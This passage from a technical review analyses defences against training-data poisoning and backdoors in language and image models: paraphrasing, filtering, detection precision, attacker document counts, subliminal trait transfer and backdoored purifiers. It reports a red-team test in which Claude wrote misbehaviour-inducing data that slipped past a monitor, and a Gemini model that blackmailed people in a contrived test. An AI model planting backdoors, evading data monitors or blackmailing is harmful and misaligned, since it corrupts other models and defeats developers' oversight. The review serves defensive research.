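Some defences leave the poisoned text in place and restrict the training instead. MuScleLoRA, by Wu and colleagues, freezes an existing language model and trains only small additions to it. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which represents the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix, a rank of 8 reduces the number of trained values from about 590,000 to about 12,000. MuScleLoRA also rescales parts of the addition and uses a few dozen trusted examples to steer each update. Average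 attack success fell below 15% over several classification datasets, with triggers that included sentence structure and style.

Yang and colleagues changed the loss instead. The usual loss for an example grows without limit as the model's probability for the given answer approaches zero, so false answers with very low probability influence the model most. Their version gradually mixes the model's own prediction into the target answer, which caps this influence.

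Wu and colleagues found that language models learned the backdoor faster than the real task, whereas Yang and colleagues found that code models learned the main patterns first and became sensitive to triggers later. The tasks may explain the disagreement, since a classifier only has to link a trigger to one label, while the code models had to produce malicious code. Image researchers reached similarly opposite conclusions about triggers and random label errors.

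| Defence | What it does | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| ONION | Deletes improbable words | Mainly prompts, sometimes training data |
| Search for recurring elements | Deletes examples | Training data |
| Paraphrasing | Rewrites the text | Training data or prompts |
| IBProtector | Masks tokens | Prompts only |
| MuScleLoRA and the bounded loss | Restrict learning | Training procedure, with the data unchanged |

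### Why rewriting weakens a signal without erasing it

Of the methods in this table, paraphrasing is the most similar to the image purifiers. A language model rewrites each document while preserving its meaning, and the defender trains on the rewrite instead of the original. The defender doesn't set a rate in bits, but only the information that the paraphraser keeps from the original reaches the trained model.

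Let S be the attacker's choice, for instance whether a document is slanted or neutral, X the document and X′ the rewritten version. If the paraphraser learns about S only from X, the data-processing inequality applies:

I(S;X′) ≤ I(S;X)

Rewriting can't add information about the attacker's choice. It removes all of that information only if the rewritten versions of slanted and neutral documents have exactly the same distribution.

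The same inequality holds for the KL divergence between slanted and neutral text. In the earlier example, the slanted writer chose the kinder word 70% of the time. Suppose a paraphraser replaces half of these words, choosing evenly between kinder and harsher ones, and copies the rest. The kinder word now appears 60% of the time, and the divergence is

0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.029 bits

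per choice. Halving the slant has removed about three quarters of the evidence in each document, but 1,000 documents still contain about 730 bits of it.

Summarising a document may remove less poison than the cut in length suggests. Suppose an author slants a document by choosing the kinder of two words 70% of the time. A summary that is a tenth as long and keeps the author's wording has a tenth as many of these choices, but the kinder word still makes up 70% of them, so training data made of such summaries keeps the same slant in fewer words. Summaries also keep the main claim and drop asides, so a false main claim would be among the last things removed.

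The inequality concerns information and doesn't determine how strongly a trained model responds. A rewriter could in principle make a weak signal easier to learn. Similarly, *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which adding clean examples sometimes strengthened a backdoor.

When the data consists of questions and answers, a defender can do more than paraphrase. If the questions are trustworthy, a clean model can answer them without seeing the old answers, so the new answers contain no information about the attacker's choice. Engels and Nanda (2026) report some evidence for this approach in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*. They studied a version of Gemini that blackmailed people in a contrived test and was confused about dates, and traced both problems largely to the model that had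 written its training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed these behaviours, whereas dropping the prompts did not. A web page has no such question, so a rewriter has to read the suspect text.

### Paraphrasing in the Phantom Transfer tests

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) directly tested paraphrasing as a defence for training data. Their poisoned data consists of short answers to general questions. The answers carry a faint preference for a chosen target (a person, country or religion) without openly mentioning it. They fine-tuned several language models on about 52,000 such answers, then asked each model 50 variants of a question about its favourite leader, country or religion. Models trained on a clean version of the data almost never named the target.

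For the paraphrasing defence, GPT-5.1-mini rewrote every answer. The table shows how often the trained model named the target, in per cent. For the comparison columns, the team removed a random tenth of the data and changed nothing else.

| Target | GPT-4.1, comparison | GPT-4.1, paraphrased | GPT-4.1 mini, comparison | GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64 | 44 | 66 | 32 |
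| Ronald Reagan | 80 | 60 | 78 | 24 |
| Stalin | 33 | 8 | 59 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 44 | 36 | 52 |

Paraphrasing lowered the average from 57% to 39% in GPT-4.1 and from 60% to 33% in the smaller model, removing about 31% and 46% of the effect, respectively. Draganov and colleagues call these reductions marginal, but they are larger than that word suggests. They are consistent with a filter that weakens a signal without erasing it.

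The individual figures are less certain. If the model answered each question once, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The drop from 50% to 44% and the one increase, from 36% to 52%, could both be due to chance. On a broader measure that also counts closely related answers, the smaller model's rate for the United Kingdom fell from 52% to 40%.

So much got through partly because many answers are so short that there is hardly anything to reword. One consists only of a temperature, "59°". In another, the paraphraser did remove a British expression, changing "bin liners" to "trash bags".

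Detection did worse than paraphrasing. The team gave a language-model judge a full description of the attack, including the target, and had it remove suspicious answers. It flagged 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned data, and GPT-4.1 trained on the rest still named the four targets 66%, 64%, 22% and 56% of the time. A search for unusual word frequencies flagged at most 5.4%. Simpler versions of both methods had found every example in a standard backdoor dataset with the odd string "BadMagick" as its trigger. They also flagged 7.8% and 3.6% of a clean dataset, so the little they flagged in the poisoned data is probably mostly false alarms.

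The team even trained a classifier on real poisoned samples to sort answers into clean ones and those poisoned for each of the four targets. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A single answer apparently contains very little evidence of the slant, as in the calculation with kinder and harsher words. Filtering with this classifier reduced the rate for Stalin to zero in GPT-4.1 mini, but the rates for the other three targets stayed between 34% and 56%.

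These tests were unusually favourable to the attacker because every answer in the dataset was poisoned. In separate experiments with smaller datasets, the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. Mixing 2,000 poisoned answers with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. Someone who controls only a small part of a corpus would therefore expect much less from this attack, unlike the backdoors that need about 250 documents. The attack also worked better with more open-ended questions. With 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended questions, the trained model named the target more than half the time, but with moderately open-ended ones the rate stayed below 20%.

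The team also tested a backdoor version, in which the preference appears mainly when the prompt refers to a particular politician. Half of its 50,000 examples were poisoned, and it also survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing. Questioning the finished models was considerably better at detecting the ordinary attack than the backdoor. When another model judged their answers to direct questions, its verdict was "something is off" in every test of the ordinary attack and in 30% of tests of a clean model.

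Developers also train models on records of AI agents at work, and a similar problem affects these records. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that a disposition of the model that produced the records can persist after a defender filters out the harmful actions.

### When the rewriter is the source

The data-processing inequality covers only the attacker's signal. A paraphraser can add a signal of its own, and research suggests this is a real risk because of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that another model wrote about something else. In the original 2025 experiments, a model trained on number sequences from a model that favoured owls named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Anthropic's account of that work reports that neither language-model classifiers nor manual inspection could reliably find the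 trait in the data, and that the trait did not pass between models with different base models, such as from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether a paraphraser can pass on a trait in this way. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and then to paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other subjects as faithfully as possible. A second model scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and they discarded any that scored 0.95 or below or contained words related to the animal. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

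| Paraphraser's favourite | Increase in the trained model's preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not statistically significant) |
| Elephant | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.1 |

The increases are relative to a model trained on paraphrases that the same paraphraser wrote without the instruction. The meaning of the sentences made little difference, as the increase was 18.1 points when the originals criticised dolphins and 12.8 points when they criticised eagles. Another judge rejected only about 1% to 2% of the accepted paraphrases. The team read the rejected paraphrases of the critical sentences and found nine that had softened or reversed the criticism. Unfaithful rewriting therefore probably doesn't explain the result, though the team didn't fully check the paraphrases' fidelity by hand.

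This is a reason for defenders to use different models as paraphraser and student, and to test the paraphraser for unwanted traits first. Using a different model may not be enough, because the preferences in *Phantom Transfer* passed from one model family to another. Summarising has the same weakness. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that a preference for whales passed through summaries at a rate close to 100%, while a preference for giraffes did not pass at all.

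Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, the same low-rank training that MuScleLoRA uses against backdoors. Gisler and colleagues trained their models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of its method.

The signal may also be less evenly spread than in the example with kinder and harsher words. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much each token in a text favours a model with a given trait over a neutral one. On average, the five strongest tokens accounted for 67% of the total for a love of owls and 71% for malicious responses. A rewriter that changed only those tokens could remove much of the signal with little damage to the text, but finding them this way requires knowing the trait in advance.

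### Poison in what a story teaches

The signals above are in the wording, so a better paraphraser might remove more of them, but it would be less useful against poison in the content. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a stress test at Anthropic in which they instructed the company's model Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misbehave. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to one Anthropic uses on its real training data, and Claude could practise against the test monitor.

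After enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by placing the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The test was deliberately one-sided, and in practice the monitor is only one of several defences. The team didn't test paraphrasing, but a faithful paraphrase of a story keeps its characters, actions and outcomes, so it is unlikely to help if a model learns the misbehaviour from the plot.

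## Filtering a whole pretraining corpus

Most tests of purification use datasets of tens of thousands of items, with at least one poisoned item in every thousand. A pretraining corpus can contain billions of documents, so a few hundred poisoned documents would make up less than one in a million. How good a filter has to be depends on whether such a small share can do harm.

### How many documents a filter can miss

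Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens each. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data to plant a simple backdoor that makes the model output gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged.

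With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. The team found the same pattern for a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. It also held when they fine-tuned finished models with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples.

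A filter therefore has to be judged by how many poisoned documents it leaves. If it neutralises 90% of them, 1,000 planted documents leave 100, and this backdoor would probably fail. But 2,500 planted documents leave 250, which is enough. To leave no more than 100, the filter has to neutralise the following share:

| Documents planted | Share to neutralise |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
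| 2,500 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% |

If a filter removes 90% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant ten times as many to get the same number through. Graf and colleagues estimated a 0.13% success rate for comment sections. At that rate, getting 250 documents in takes about 190,000 attempts without the filter and 1.9 million with it. The extra attempts are a real obstacle, though perhaps not for someone with automated accounts.

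This arithmetic treats the filter's misses as random, but documents in one attack usually resemble each other, so a real filter is more likely to stop nearly all of them or nearly none. A purifier may also weaken every poisoned document a little instead of neutralising most of them completely, and the experiments don't show how many weakened documents would have the same effect as 250 intact ones.

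The figure of 250 also comes from very simple backdoors. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) studied a more complicated backdoor in models that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the model run a command chosen by the attacker. The table shows how often a 4-billion-parameter model produced that command at least once in 32 tries, after pretraining on 100 billion tokens and further training on clean data.

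| Poisoned documents | Share of corpus | Prompts on which the attack worked |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| about 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

Each row is a single training run, so the difference between the first two means little. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters must catch almost every poisoned item. Their own figures are more encouraging for this trigger, which was a rare string. A filter that removed 90% of the 500,000 documents would leave about 50,000, and the attack's success rate would fall from 20% to around 1%. With a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests, the attack worked on 92.7% of prompts at the highest poison rate, the only rate the team tested for that trigger.

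Later training on clean data may not remove the poisoning that a filter misses. Souly and colleagues saw the German backdoor fade slowly when they continued pretraining on clean text. But in the tests by Hu and colleagues, the naturally occurring trigger worked about as well after three stages of clean training (92.7%) as after the first (92.0%). It also worked better in larger models (13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters and 92.7% at 4 billion).

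Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for a different kind of poison, text that favours one company over a competitor. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The two studies differ in the poison, the size of the models and the later training, so it isn't clear which trend would hold for a much larger model.

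### When the share of poison matters

A backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, but poison can also make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. In their training runs it roughly followed

damage ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens, and C and a are fitted constants. The exponent a determines how much a filter helps, since removing 90% of the poison divides the damage by 10^a.

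The simplest theory gives a = 2. Training on clean data ends near the bottom of a smooth valley in the model's loss. A little poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and the loss there rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues prove that only whole-number powers can appear under these smooth conditions. The exponents they measured weren't whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, so this theory can't fully explain them.

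They propose that the cause is rare, extreme examples. Suppose training limits how much influence any single example can have, and call the limit τ. A higher limit preserves more of the genuine information in rare examples, so the error from cutting them off shrinks as τ^−β. It also gives the poison more influence, which grows as ε × τ^γ. Setting the limit where the two errors balance gives

a = 2β / (β + γ)

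which is below 2 and needn't be a whole number.

The team solved one case exactly, a linear regression in which the share of examples larger than t falls as t^−q. For q = 3, the theory predicts:

| Setting | Exponent a | Damage left after removing 90% of the poison |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth theory | 2 | 1/100 |
| Far more examples than parameters | 2 − 2/q ≈ 1.33 | about 1/22 |
| Examples and parameters in fixed proportion | q/(q + 2) = 0.6 | about 1/4 |

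A filter may therefore reduce general damage by much less than the smooth theory suggests. The link between this regression and real language models is still a hypothesis, and the training runs used more poison than backdoor studies do.

The theory and the 250-document result concern different kinds of harm, so they don't conflict. Perplexity on clean text is therefore a poor test of whether a filter has removed a backdoor. On the general benchmarks that Hu and colleagues used, poisoned models with 4 billion parameters scored 58.5% and clean models of the same size scored 58.3%.

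### When dilution makes poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where adding clean data strengthens poison. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts that contained the name "Michael". The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists that the ordinary model had written for prompts without that name, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

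They found the effect in other settings too. With 600 outdated bird names as poison, adding 20,000 current bird names raised the share of answers in a 19th-century style from 8.1% to 71.9%, again only for Michael. Adding clean digits also helped a small classifier of handwritten digits learn a trigger. It applied the trigger 60.5% of the time to kinds of digit that had never carried it in training, up from 9.8%.

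The proposed explanation is that poisoned examples on their own are ambiguous. The task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always appear together, and the model tends to link the new behaviour to the task. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model. With the constants they chose for illustration, and clean data that matches the poisoned task exactly, it becomes

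L = 1 / (1 + 1,500/p + 1,500/(50 + n))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and L is the strength of the behaviour when the trigger is present, from 0 to 1.

This has an odd consequence for purification. Take a dataset of 5,000 poisoned examples and nothing else:

| Treatment | Poisoned | Clean | Strength L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Delete 90% of the poison | 500 | 0 | 0.03 |
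| Purify 90% of the poison | 500 | 4,500 | 0.23 |

The purified examples provide the contrast the attack lacked. This is consistent with the real experiments, in which training sets of 30,000 lists produced the German backdoor 0% of the time when all the lists were poisoned and 58.7% of the time when 30% were.

A web corpus usually already contains plenty of clean text, so purification would add less contrast. With 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, the formula gives 0.76 before a 90% filter and 0.25 after it. The clean data also has to resemble the poison to have an effect, and general instruction data had none in the German test. When the average training step contained less than one poisoned example, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again, and most poison in a web corpus would be at least that rare. In its language-model experiments, the team only fine-tuned small models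 and didn't test pretraining.

The finding matters more for how developers test data. A developer might train a small model on one suspicious source alone, see nothing wrong, and then add the source to a corpus that contains the contrast the source lacked.

### Finding one item in a million

Purification changes every document, so a developer might prefer to find the poisoned ones and leave the rest unchanged. Yu and colleagues adapted D-VAE to detect poison. They train its first stage on a partly poisoned dataset and add the perturbations it estimates to every image. A classifier trained on the result relies on these perturbations. When it classifies the original images, it gets the poisoned ones right and most of the clean ones wrong, so the detector flags every image that the classifier labels correctly.

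With 20% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by EM, the detector caught all 10,000 poisoned images. Its precision, the share of flagged images that were poisoned, was 70.9%, so it also flagged about 4,100 of the 40,000 clean images, a false-alarm rate of about 10%. EM is the easiest to detect of the four attacks tested. The false-alarm rates below are percentages of clean images, calculated from the published recall and precision.

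| Attack | 80% poisoned | 40% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| LSP | 13 | 16 | 28 |
| OPS | 33 | 26 | 34 |
| REM | 21 | 36 | 55 |

About 10% is probably close to the best this method can do on CIFAR-10, because a classifier that guesses among ten classes is right a tenth of the time. More classes should lower the rate. For LSP and REM, though, the rate rises as the poison becomes rarer.

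Precision falls as poisoned items become rarer, even when the false-alarm rate stays the same. For EM, precision was 97.8% when 80% of the images were poisoned and 70.9% when 20% were. If only one item in a million were poisoned and the detector still caught it, a 10% false-alarm rate would mean also flagging about 100,000 clean items, so only about one flagged item in 100,000 would be poisoned. For half of the flagged items to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a million.

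Even this assumes too much, because D-VAE has to learn the perturbation from the dataset and would have almost nothing to learn from if only one example in a million were poisoned. The lowest poisoned share Yu and colleagues tested was 20%.

Because precision is low, developers can't check the flagged items by hand, but they could drop them all and lose a tenth of the corpus. Developers already discard far more. The standard cleaning pipeline that Graf and colleagues used removed 94.5% of the pages with inserted comments after text extraction, and 92.8% of those with natural comments. The larger risk is that false alarms fall mostly on one kind of page, such as pages in a particular dialect.

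Yu and colleagues combined detection with purification. With 20% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the resulting classifiers reached 90.6% to 93.5% accuracy across seven attacks, compared with about 85% for JPEG compression.

### The cost of purifying everything

Purifying the whole corpus avoids the tradeoff between missed poison and false alarms, but if one item in a million is poisoned, it also changes the 999,999 clean ones. It also takes a lot of computation. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, training the two D-VAEs took 23 minutes on one graphics card, and running them over the data three times took just under 2 minutes.

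We can estimate the filtering time for a billion web images by assuming that each is 224 × 224 pixels, that the card is the same, and that time grows in proportion to the total number of pixels. At that size, each image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR image.

| Step | Time on one card |
|---|---|
| Train on all images, 60 passes per network | about 43 years |
| Train on all images, 20 passes per network | about 14 years |
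| Train on 1% of the images, 60 passes per network | about 5 months |
| Run the trained filter over all images | up to 3.7 years |

With 1,000 such cards, running the filter would take a day or two. A large developer could afford this, particularly after training on a sample. The estimate leaves out the time to load and store the images, but it may overstate the networks' own running time, because Yu and colleagues shrank large images more heavily inside the first-stage network. The diffusion method of Struppek and colleagues takes almost a second per image, so it would need about 30 years on one card.

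For text, a common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while reading or writing a token takes two. A rewriter that reads each document and writes a version of the same length uses four. Rewriting the corpus would therefore add about two thirds to the computation if the rewriter is as large as the model being trained, or about 7% if it is a tenth of the size. In practice, the added computing time would be proportionally higher, because graphics cards are less efficient at writing text one token at a time than at training.

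Labels are harder to supply than computing power because most web images lack the classes that D-VAE and the detector need. Yu and colleagues leave attacks on training without labels to future work. A developer could use topics assigned by another model as classes, but averaging would reveal a shared perturbation only if those topics matched the groups the attacker used.

Purification also removes legitimate detail. D-VAE's lower accuracy on clean images is one measure of this loss, but it doesn't show whether street signs are still legible or rare insects still recognisable in filtered photographs. A model trained on web images might be expected to learn both.

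A filter that removed text just for being rare would remove rare facts along with rare poison. A village that appears on 250 web pages is as rare as a backdoor in 250 documents, so the filter can't tell them apart by frequency alone. It needs another signal, such as the strangeness of the trigger or the source of the page.

### Who trains the filter

A developer who downloads a purifier has to trust whoever made it. Li, Pang and colleagues showed in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) that diffusion purifiers can contain backdoors. Their compromised purifiers worked normally on ordinary images and on adversarial images without the trigger. When the trigger was present, the purifier preserved the harmful change instead of removing it, and accuracy after purification fell by more than 80%.

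The team considered two ways a defender could end up with a backdoored purifier. The defender might download a compromised model to avoid the long training, which took more than two weeks on eight graphics cards for one diffusion model of bedroom pictures. Or the defender might start with a sound model and adapt it with web data that an attacker had partly poisoned. The team's purifiers clean the inputs of a trained classifier, but a corpus filter with a similar backdoor could let an attacker's chosen images through while passing every routine test.

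Learned compressors have the same weakness. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression via Adaptive Frequency Trigger* (2023), which shares several authors with the D-VAE paper, describes backdoors in neural networks that compress images.

Training the filter on the suspect corpus, as D-VAE does, avoids having to trust a supplier but exposes the filter to the poison. For a language model that writes training data, how much this exposure matters depends on the text it is given. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on poisoned data and asked them ordinary questions, as developers do to produce synthetic training data. Less than 0.1% of the answers contained the poison. The team explains that ordinary questions seldom touch on the attacker's subject. At most 0.24% did in the large question sets they examined. Raising the share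 of poison doesn't help the attacker much, because somebody else chooses the questions.

Liang and colleagues also showed that an attacker can get much more poison into the answers by designing it to spread. The next model then became about as compromised as the first.

Their reassuring result for ordinary poison may not apply to a model that rewrites documents. A rewriter processes the whole corpus, so if it had learned a backdoor from that corpus, it would encounter the trigger in the documents it was supposed to clean. A rewriter trained on older or more carefully selected text would be safer.

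### Compression that developers already use

Some pipelines compress their data for reasons unrelated to security. Many models that generate or interpret images train on the output of an image tokeniser, which turns each picture into a grid of entries from a fixed codebook. PureVQ-GAN uses a similar codebook, and it almost eliminated the effect of three faint poisons on CIFAR-10. This is indirect evidence that a tokeniser would weaken the same kind of noise.

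This comparison calls for caution because PureVQ-GAN turns its code back into a picture, whereas a model that uses a tokeniser learns from the code itself. If a perturbation is just strong enough to change an entry, the model receives a different symbol, so a faint change in the picture may become a large one in the training data. Developers also want tokenisers that reproduce pictures accurately, which means finer grids or larger codebooks, and both leave more room for poison.

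Developers sometimes have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner training text, and Graf and colleagues directly tested which poisons survive this. Rewriting removed the signal from artificial strings, including those meant to make a model produce gibberish, but preserved about two thirds of the false claims meant to change what a model believes.

The gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues is of the first kind, so rewriting the corpus would probably stop it, even if an attacker planted far more than 250 documents. Rewriting helps little against false claims, since an attacker could compensate by planting one and a half times as many. Preferences spread thinly through the wording also partly survive, as Draganov and colleagues found when they paraphrased fine-tuning data.

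The same test gives a rough idea of the damage to clean text. A rewriter usually can't distinguish true claims in comments from false ones, so if it drops a third of the false ones, it may well drop a similar share of true ones in the same position.

The benefit also depends on whether the developer keeps the original pages and how many rewrites each page gets. If the developer adds the rewrites to the corpus and keeps the originals, rewriting removes no poison. If the developer replaces each page with four different rewrites, and each rewrite keeps a false claim two thirds of the time, the corpus will contain an average of 2.7 copies of the claim for every one the attacker planted.
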